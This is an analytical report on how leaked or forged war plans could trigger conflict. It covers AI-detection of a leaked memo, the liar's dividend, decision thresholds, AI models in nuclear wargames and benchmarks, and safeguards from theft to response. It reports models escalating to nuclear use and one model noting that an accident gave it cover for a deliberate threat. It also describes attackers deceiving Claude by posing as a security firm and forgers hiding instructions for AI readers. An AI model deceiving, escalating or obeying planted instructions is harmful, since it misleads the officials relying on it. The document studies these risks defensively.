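A memo that surfaced in August 2026 was even harder to judge. According to Meduza's *Hackers published a 'Sberbank memo' war-gaming eight endings to the war* (2026), a group called Black Mirror published screenshots of what it said was an analysis from the correspondence of German Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank. The memo put the chance of a decisive Russian victory in Ukraine at 7 per cent and the chance of a frozen conflict brokered by President Trump at 32 per cent. It also estimated that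 Russia's economy could hold out for another 12 to 18 months under current conditions.

Nobody has confirmed that the memo is authentic, and Sberbank had not commented. A source in Russian finance, who had not seen the original, suspected that a chatbot wrote it. Pangram, a service that detects AI-written text, classified 83 per cent of the English text as machine-generated. Even if that is correct, the memo could be genuine, because bank analysts use chatbots too. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of forgers and 60 per cent of real analysts wrote such memos with AI, knowing that a memo was machine-written would multiply the odds of forgery by only 1.5.

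For a government in Kyiv, the memo's authenticity would matter less than its relevance. A Ukrainian official who proved that Gref had received it would still know very little about what Putin intended. The memo is dated April 2026, before Ukraine stepped up its strikes on Russian refineries, so its economic forecast was already out of date. The forecast also came from a bank, which doesn't decide when Russia stops fighting.

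### The liar's dividend

Easily made forgeries also help people who have been exposed by genuine evidence. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant was presented with a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants read about the remark, and in two of the experiments others watched the video.

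The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four experiments the politician either made no response, suggested that nobody could tell what was true any more, or blamed opponents for spreading a false story. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

After a written story, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read the story without a rebuttal opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false claim that the story was fake. Support also rose among people outside the politician's party.

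The effect was much weaker against video. Three of four comparisons showed no significant gain. The fourth showed an increase of 0.14 after the politician attacked opponents in November 2022, just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. Video may be less convincing evidence now, since realistic fakes have become far easier to make.

Several other results limit the finding. Claiming that a story was fake worked better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance, so some of the benefit may come from denial itself. Only the last experiment, which asked more directly about belief, found that the false claims made people less likely to believe the story. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the gain, which was small to begin with.

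The participants were voters judging politicians who no longer held office, whereas a foreign ministry judging a rival's war plan has its own intelligence and little reason to be loyal to the accused. The results therefore apply best to a leader's audience at home. Leaked plans are usually text, the form in which the lie worked best. An exposed government could therefore probably keep some public support at home even if every foreign government knew the plan was real, and that support would make the plan easier to carry out.

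### Acting on a fake and dismissing a true warning

A government that believes a forged attack order may mobilise against a neighbour that had no plan to attack, and the neighbour may then mobilise in response. If the order is real and the government dismisses it, its air force may be destroyed before it can take off. Measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other. If Belmark demands a valid signature and two independent sources, fewer forgeries will fool it, but it will also reject real warnings that arrive only as a photograph from a single clerk.

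How much proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that a surprise attack would do it 100 units of harm, and that any of three responses would prevent all of it. If no attack was coming, quietly recalling officers from leave would do 2 units of harm, a public mobilisation 20 and a first strike 300. A response is worthwhile if the probability of an attack exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and 100. The thresholds are therefore about 2 per cent for recalling officers, 17 per cent for mobilising and 75 per cent for striking. A government in the last row of the table above, which puts the probability of an attack at 25 per cent, should recall its officers and perhaps mobilise, but a first strike would be reckless.

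The errors also make each other more likely over time. After each exposed forgery, officials expect more forgeries and trust the next true warning less. Similarly, the false claims about Iraq's weapons later made France and Germany doubt the warnings about Ukraine.

### Asking an AI model for advice

An official who has a few hours to judge a thousand leaked pages may well ask a language model what they mean. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence what those humans read. Researchers have tested how models behave in simulated crises, but so far not how they interpret leaked documents for officials.

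*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

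At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two a random accident built into the simulation escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to all-out war.

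GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, this may be the most relevant result for leaks, because a leaked order with a date on it gives its reader a deadline.

The rules probably explain some of the aggression. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that held back was likely to lose. Real leaders also have to consider how much damage their country would suffer even if it won. The exact percentages are also unreliable because there were only 21 games.

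*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Here the models advised a real state and picked from a short list of options. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, up to 22 per cent of the time for the Chinese model GLM-4.7.

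The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's models made about 31 decisions in an average game. If those decisions were independent, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would lead to nuclear use in almost half of games. The rest of the difference in results probably comes from the rules, the rivalry and the different versions of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark.

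For an official who wants advice, the inconsistency may matter more than the averages. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. The models also recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

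The language of a question can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested this, and as Jensen and colleagues summarise the result, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Two allies could therefore ask the same model about the same leak in different languages and receive different advice.

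None of this shows that a model would advise worse than a person. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models were more aggressive in some set-ups, depending on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just name the team's actions. Payne's description of the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the humans overstates these mixed results.

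The models in these studies are also out of date. By December 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.2 and Google to Gemini 4. The newer models might be calmer or more aggressive, and nobody can tell which from the older results.

More importantly, none of these experiments measured how a model reacts to a leaked document. Payne varied the opponents and scenarios, and Jensen and colleagues varied the state and the framing of the question. Payne's game came closest, because each side had secrets worth leaking. When an accident made a move more aggressive than a model had intended, only that model was told about the accident. In one game Claude wrote that its accident might give it cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. If that note had leaked, the opponent would have seen that the first move was a mistake and that the next would be deliberate. Payne did not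 test whether such a leak would have calmed the game or made it worse.

These experiments therefore don't show whether AI advisers would overreact to a leak or handle it sensibly. They also don't show whether a model would notice that someone had picked the most alarming page, whether it would mistake a contingency plan for a decision, or whether officials would follow its advice. The benchmark did not include the option of asking for more information, which is often the best response to an unexplained document.

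Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by giving a model the same crisis with no document, a genuine contingency plan, a signed order or a forged one, and repeating each version many times. They could then give the same material to experienced officials. They should also include files in which a forger has hidden instructions to the model, because a hostile state that expected its rival to consult an AI could tailor its leak to the AI. Hackers already use this trick against AI systems that read email.

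## Safeguards at each stage, from theft to response

A leaked plan can start a war only if somebody copies it, somebody publishes or delivers it, and a leader acts on it. Governments, AI companies and newspapers can interrupt this sequence at several points. But most measures that keep a misleading document from causing a war would also hide or delay a true warning of an attack.

### Before theft

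A government can reduce the risk of a leak by letting fewer people read each file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who can open a war plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 9.5 per cent if 10,000 people can open it, and 0.2 per cent if only 200 can.

Jack Teixeira, who leaked the Discord documents in 2023, was a junior airman working in IT, but he had access to a network that American agencies use to share top secret intelligence. His superiors repeatedly admonished him for reading intelligence unrelated to his job and taking notes on it, according to a court filing cited by TIME. The Air Force found that people had confused permission to use a classified system with a need to know what was on it. The Air Force also blamed poor supervision of night shifts and inconsistent rules for reporting security incidents, according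 to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The Pentagon tightened its rules after a 45-day review. Defense One's *Pentagon will create office to monitor users and insider threats* (2023) describes plans for an office to oversee what people do on its networks and a central system for tracking its secret facilities. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, also ordered the appointment of officers to control top secret material. According to Task & Purpose, he told Pentagon organisations outside the intelligence community to explain why their staff needed access to especially restricted intelligence. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* describes how the Air Force took Teixeira's unit off its mission and made its personnel attend security training.

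A senior official told reporters that monitoring software should alert security staff if "someone was doing something unusual on the system" (CNN, 2023). Such alerts are hard to use because leakers are rare. If 5 of 100,000 users are leaking, and the software flags 90 per cent of leakers and 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people and four or five leakers.

No public evidence shows whether the changes prevented any leaks, and the Pentagon would have little reason to announce a leak it had stopped. The changes did not stop someone from giving The Washington Post details of the Pentagon's orders book in August 2026. An alarm for bulk copying would not detect a general describing a document to a reporter from his notes, as Brett Sylvia allegedly did. Monitoring is more clearly useful after a leak. The case against Ian Brinksman, the CIA contractor, depends partly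 on records of which reports he opened.

Restricting access to intelligence can itself make a crisis more dangerous. American agencies widened access after the attacks of September 2001, partly because separate offices had held different pieces of information about the plot. In 1983, Oleg Gordievsky's reports did not reach the officers who had to respond to the Soviet alert.

Because an intruder can now use AI to sort files before copying them, security staff need to watch for unusual reading as well as unusual copying. A ministry can also limit its AI agents to the files each task requires and block them from sending anything outside the ministry.

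Deleting old plans leaves less for a thief to find, but it can destroy the proof that a minister rejected them. A ministry could instead print the decision on every page, for example "option, rejected 4 March". A thief could remove the line, but a reader who knew the ministry's format would notice it was missing.

### At AI companies

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can look for customers who are using it to break into networks. Anthropic caught the Chinese group of 2025 this way, but only after the group had broken into a handful of its targets. The hackers had split their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a security firm. A company is more likely to notice such a campaign if it examines everything an account does over several days. But it then has to read more of its customers' work, and genuine security firms will often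 trigger the same alarms.

Companies can also offer their strongest cyber models only to vetted users, at least at first, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same help. But a small country's foreign ministry, which may have weak security, could be among the last to get access. The UK AI Security Institute ran its December test with the safeguards off, so it is also unclear how well the restrictions hold.

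Neither measure works on open-weight models. If such models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, restricting access to the closed models gives a ministry about half a year to repair its systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, so for now a ministry probably gains more from its own basic security than from an AI company's restrictions.

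### At publication

On 22 July 2024, someone using an AOL account and the name "Robert" emailed a Politico reporter what looked like internal files from Donald Trump's presidential campaign. According to The Bulwark, the files included a dossier on J. D. Vance, the vice-presidential candidate, compiled from public information. The New York Times and The Washington Post also received campaign files. Bauder (2024) reported for the Associated Press that all three outlets covered the possible hack and described the material in broad terms but did not publish its details. That September, American prosecutors charged three Iranians with the hack.

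The Times would not explain its decision. The Post's spokesperson said the paper considers whether material is authentic, what the source's motives are, and whether publication serves the public interest. *News outlets were leaked insider material from Trump campaign* reports this statement and a warning from Trump's spokesman that anyone who reprinted the files was "doing the bidding of America's enemies".

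Critics complained of a double standard, because the press had eagerly used the emails that Russia stole from Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. Ben Smith, the editor of Semafor, did not think the change was bad, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Bulwark argued that editors should consider only whether the material was verifiable and newsworthy, and that the Vance dossier seemed to be both.

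In late September an independent journalist, Ken Klippenstein, published the dossier. NBC News' *Independent journalist publishes Trump campaign document hacked by Iran* reports that at least three major outlets and two other independent journalists had already declined to publish it, citing a lack of newsworthy information. A thief needs only one willing publisher, and if 20 recipients each independently have a 90 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all of them decline is 12 per cent.

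Even so, the dossier took about nine weeks to appear, and a similar delay would outlast many military crises. But a secret war plan might not be delayed as long, because editors found the dossier dull and would be much more tempted to publish a war plan.

The case for publishing true secrets is also strong. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history, showed Americans that their governments had misled them about the Vietnam War. The email Katharine Gun leaked exposed American spying before the invasion of Iraq, and the Turkish recording of 2014 may have helped to prevent a staged attack. If newspapers refused to publish anything stolen by a foreign intelligence service, they would protect even a government planning a war of aggression.

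The Bulwark's two questions aren't enough for a war plan, because a plan can be authentic and newsworthy but still mislead readers about what a government has decided. An editor should also ask whether anyone approved the plan and what the source left out. The newspaper can then tell readers what it doesn't know and withhold details that would help an attacker, as The Washington Post did with American ships in August 2026. Asking the government whose plan leaked for comment gives it a chance to supply the missing context, though it might use the time to hide evidence or try to block the story.

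### On receipt

A government that receives a rival's plan can ask the rival about it privately before saying anything in public. This lets the rival's leader explain or back down without losing prestige. India tried this with the Kargil tapes in 1999, but Pakistan's prime minister did not withdraw his troops in the week before publication, so the case does not show that a private approach works.

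A government planning an attack will deny it, so the question should come with a request that an attacker would find hard to grant, such as moving missile launchers back to their depot or letting neutral observers watch an airfield. If a spy supplied the plan, even asking about it may expose the spy. That risk is much smaller when the plan is already online.

The receiving government should also demand to see the rest of the stolen files, which may show that a minister rejected the plan. An anonymous leaker may not reply, and the exposed government will be reluctant to open its archives to a rival. The exposed government might instead let officials from a country that both sides trust read the whole file and report only whether anyone had approved the plan. This would still reveal some secrets, and a dishonest government could remove the record of approval first.

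Inside the receiving government, a separate team can argue for an innocent reading of the leaked intelligence. Such a team could have supplied the alternatives that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found missing from the 1984 American estimates. But a leader can easily ignore people whose job is to disagree. Israel's military intelligence had a devil's-advocate unit for decades after failing to foresee the 1973 war, and Hamas still surprised it in October 2023. A team that always defends the innocent reading will be wrong whenever an attack is really coming, so it should state in advance what evidence would change its mind.

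A minimum delay before irreversible steps gives these checks time to work, as President Kennedy's six days of secrecy did in 1962. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a surprise attack would do 100 units of harm and a mistaken first strike 300. A president thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival means to attack and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that it will attack within a day. Waiting a day risks 5 units of harm (0.5 × 0.1 × 100), while striking immediately risks 150 (0.5 × 300).

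The delay should apply only to steps a leader can't undo. Recalling officers and moving aircraft out of reach should start at once. A leader in a panic can cancel a delay she imposed on herself, so the rule will be stronger if the law requires several people to agree before she can waive it.

### Between states

States use confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notices, to reduce ambiguity and mistrust or prevent escalation. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas describes these measures as flexible and says they can include exchanges of information, limits on military activity and verification.

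The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. It carried text, which is easier to translate accurately than speech. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have seen the aircraft and wondered whether the United States was joining the war. A hotline can deliver an innocent explanation while the other side is still deciding what it has seen. It also confirms who sent the message, which matters more as fakes improve, but the recipient still has to judge whether the message is true.

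Risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow have handled routine messages since 1988. The two countries agreed that year to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles, and in 1989 to give 14 days' notice of certain major exercises. If a leaked order describes bombers taking off on a date the other side has already announced for an exercise, readers can see that the order probably belongs to that exercise.

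Advance notice of a military exercise is a limited safeguard. The Soviet Union went on alert over Able Archer in 1983 even though it knew the exercise's script. An attacker can also use an announced exercise as cover, as Russia did in Belarus in February 2022.

Several channels between Washington, Moscow and Beijing still work, but the newer ones are mostly promises.

| Between | Channel | Latest known position |
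|---|---|---|
| Washington and Moscow | Hotlines | Working, according to Russia (June 2026) |
| Washington and Moscow | Arrangements on missile launches and major strategic exercises | Still in place, according to Russia (June 2026) |
| NATO and Moscow | Emergency line | Available and in use when needed, according to Russia (October 2026) |
| Washington and Beijing | Military working group on crisis communication | Met on 2–3 November 2026 |
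| Washington and Beijing | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Under negotiation (mid-November 2026) |
| Washington and Beijing | Alert channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026; procedures not public |
| All three capitals | Dialogue on nuclear risks | Pledged on 19 November 2026, with no timetable |

The claims about the Russian channels come from two Russian deputy foreign ministers. Sergei Ryabkov described the channels with the United States, according to the Russian news report *Горячие линии работают* (Life.ru, 2026). The report adds that he had said in May that Russia and the United States were holding no talks on strategic stability. Alexander Grushko described the NATO line to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, expired in February, as noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare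 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (The Brandon Sun, 2026). Russia and China have had their own agreement since 2009 to notify each other of missile launches.

The military channel between Washington and Beijing is less settled. In September the two militaries agreed to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Officials discussed further channels at the working group's November meeting (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). It was only the group's fourth meeting (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the American government were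 slowing the memorandum.

A working line also needs someone willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly conclude that the two governments should practise talking before an emergency.

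American and Chinese experts warned in September that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals, which include putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the one to Moscow, according to Prokerala's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

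The two governments have adopted part of this. In September they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other directly to AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they would share methods of testing models in a related dialogue. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the agreement includes no verification or enforcement.

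Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would stop a machine from launching a major operation in response to a leak, but it would not slow a panicked human. A declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin the day before Bessent spoke was even weaker. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

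Neither government has said whether the AI channel would cover leaks. It should at least cover cases where an AI agent steals or publishes another state's files without orders, because the victim would otherwise probably blame a government.

### A strike plan appears online

Suppose Arvenia and Belmark are in another naval standoff. On Monday evening, an anonymous account publishes an authentic Arvenian plan to strike Belmark's three main airfields with missiles at dawn on Friday. Arvenia's general staff wrote it the week before as one of four options, and the prime minister has not approved it.

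Arvenia's own safeguards have already failed. The general staff had put the plan on a network where hundreds of officers could read it, and the thief copied too little to set off an alarm. The AI company whose model the thief first used closed the account, so the thief switched to an open-weight model to finish. Two newspapers that received the plan on Sunday held it while they asked who had approved it. This delayed its release by one day, and then the thief posted it directly.

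Belmark's president had put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent. Her analysts think that a government intending to attack would have such a plan 95 times in 100, and that a government with no such intention would have one 40 times in 100, because staffs prepare options during a standoff. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, which raises her estimate to 50 per cent.

On Monday night she recalls officers and orders her aircraft to spread out to smaller airfields. She tells Arvenia's prime minister over the hotline what she is doing and why, so that he doesn't think she is preparing to strike. She also asks him to move his launchers back to their depot by Wednesday noon, with neutral observers watching. A rule she accepted in calmer times forbids her to strike first for 48 hours, and a separate team spends that time writing the argument that the plan is only an option.

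Suppose that Arvenia would grant the request 70 per cent of the time if it didn't intend to attack and 10 per cent of the time if it did. If the launchers move, her estimate of the chance that it intends to attack falls to about 13 per cent and the crisis eases. If they don't, her estimate rises to about 75 per cent, although an innocent Arvenia might have refused simply because it didn't want observers near its missiles. She should therefore ask for something that an innocent government could grant without much loss.

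In the earlier example, 75 per cent was also the threshold for a first strike, calculated for a surprise attack that would do 100 units of harm. If spreading out the aircraft cuts that harm to 40, the threshold rises to 300 divided by 340, or 88 per cent, and she can keep waiting.

If the prime minister had in fact approved the plan, several of the safeguards would have worked against Belmark.

| Safeguard | If nobody has approved the plan | If the prime minister has approved it |
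|---|---|---|
| Arvenia protects its files better | Prevents a false alarm | Deprives Belmark of a warning |
| Newspapers hold the plan | Gives them time to find the context | Shortens the warning by a day |
| Private question | Lets Arvenia explain | Arvenia lies, and may attack sooner |
| Request to move the launchers | Arvenia will probably agree | Arvenia will probably refuse, which is useful evidence |
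| Demand for the whole file | Shows the other three options | Arvenia refuses or removes the approval |
| Team arguing the innocent reading | Is right | Is wrong, and may cause delay |
| 48-hour delay before a first strike | Prevents a disastrous mistake | Rules out pre-emption until Wednesday night |
| Spreading out the aircraft | Costs little if Belmark explains it | Protects most of the air force |

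Spreading out the aircraft and asking for the launchers to move help in both cases because neither step depends on Arvenia telling the truth. Belmark should do both before it knows which case it is in. It can safely ask the private question and adopt the innocent reading only if it also takes these two steps.

The prime minister might also approve the plan after it leaks. If he sees Belmark's aircraft moving on Tuesday and no one has called to explain why, he may conclude that Belmark is about to strike first and order the attack that his staff had only drafted.
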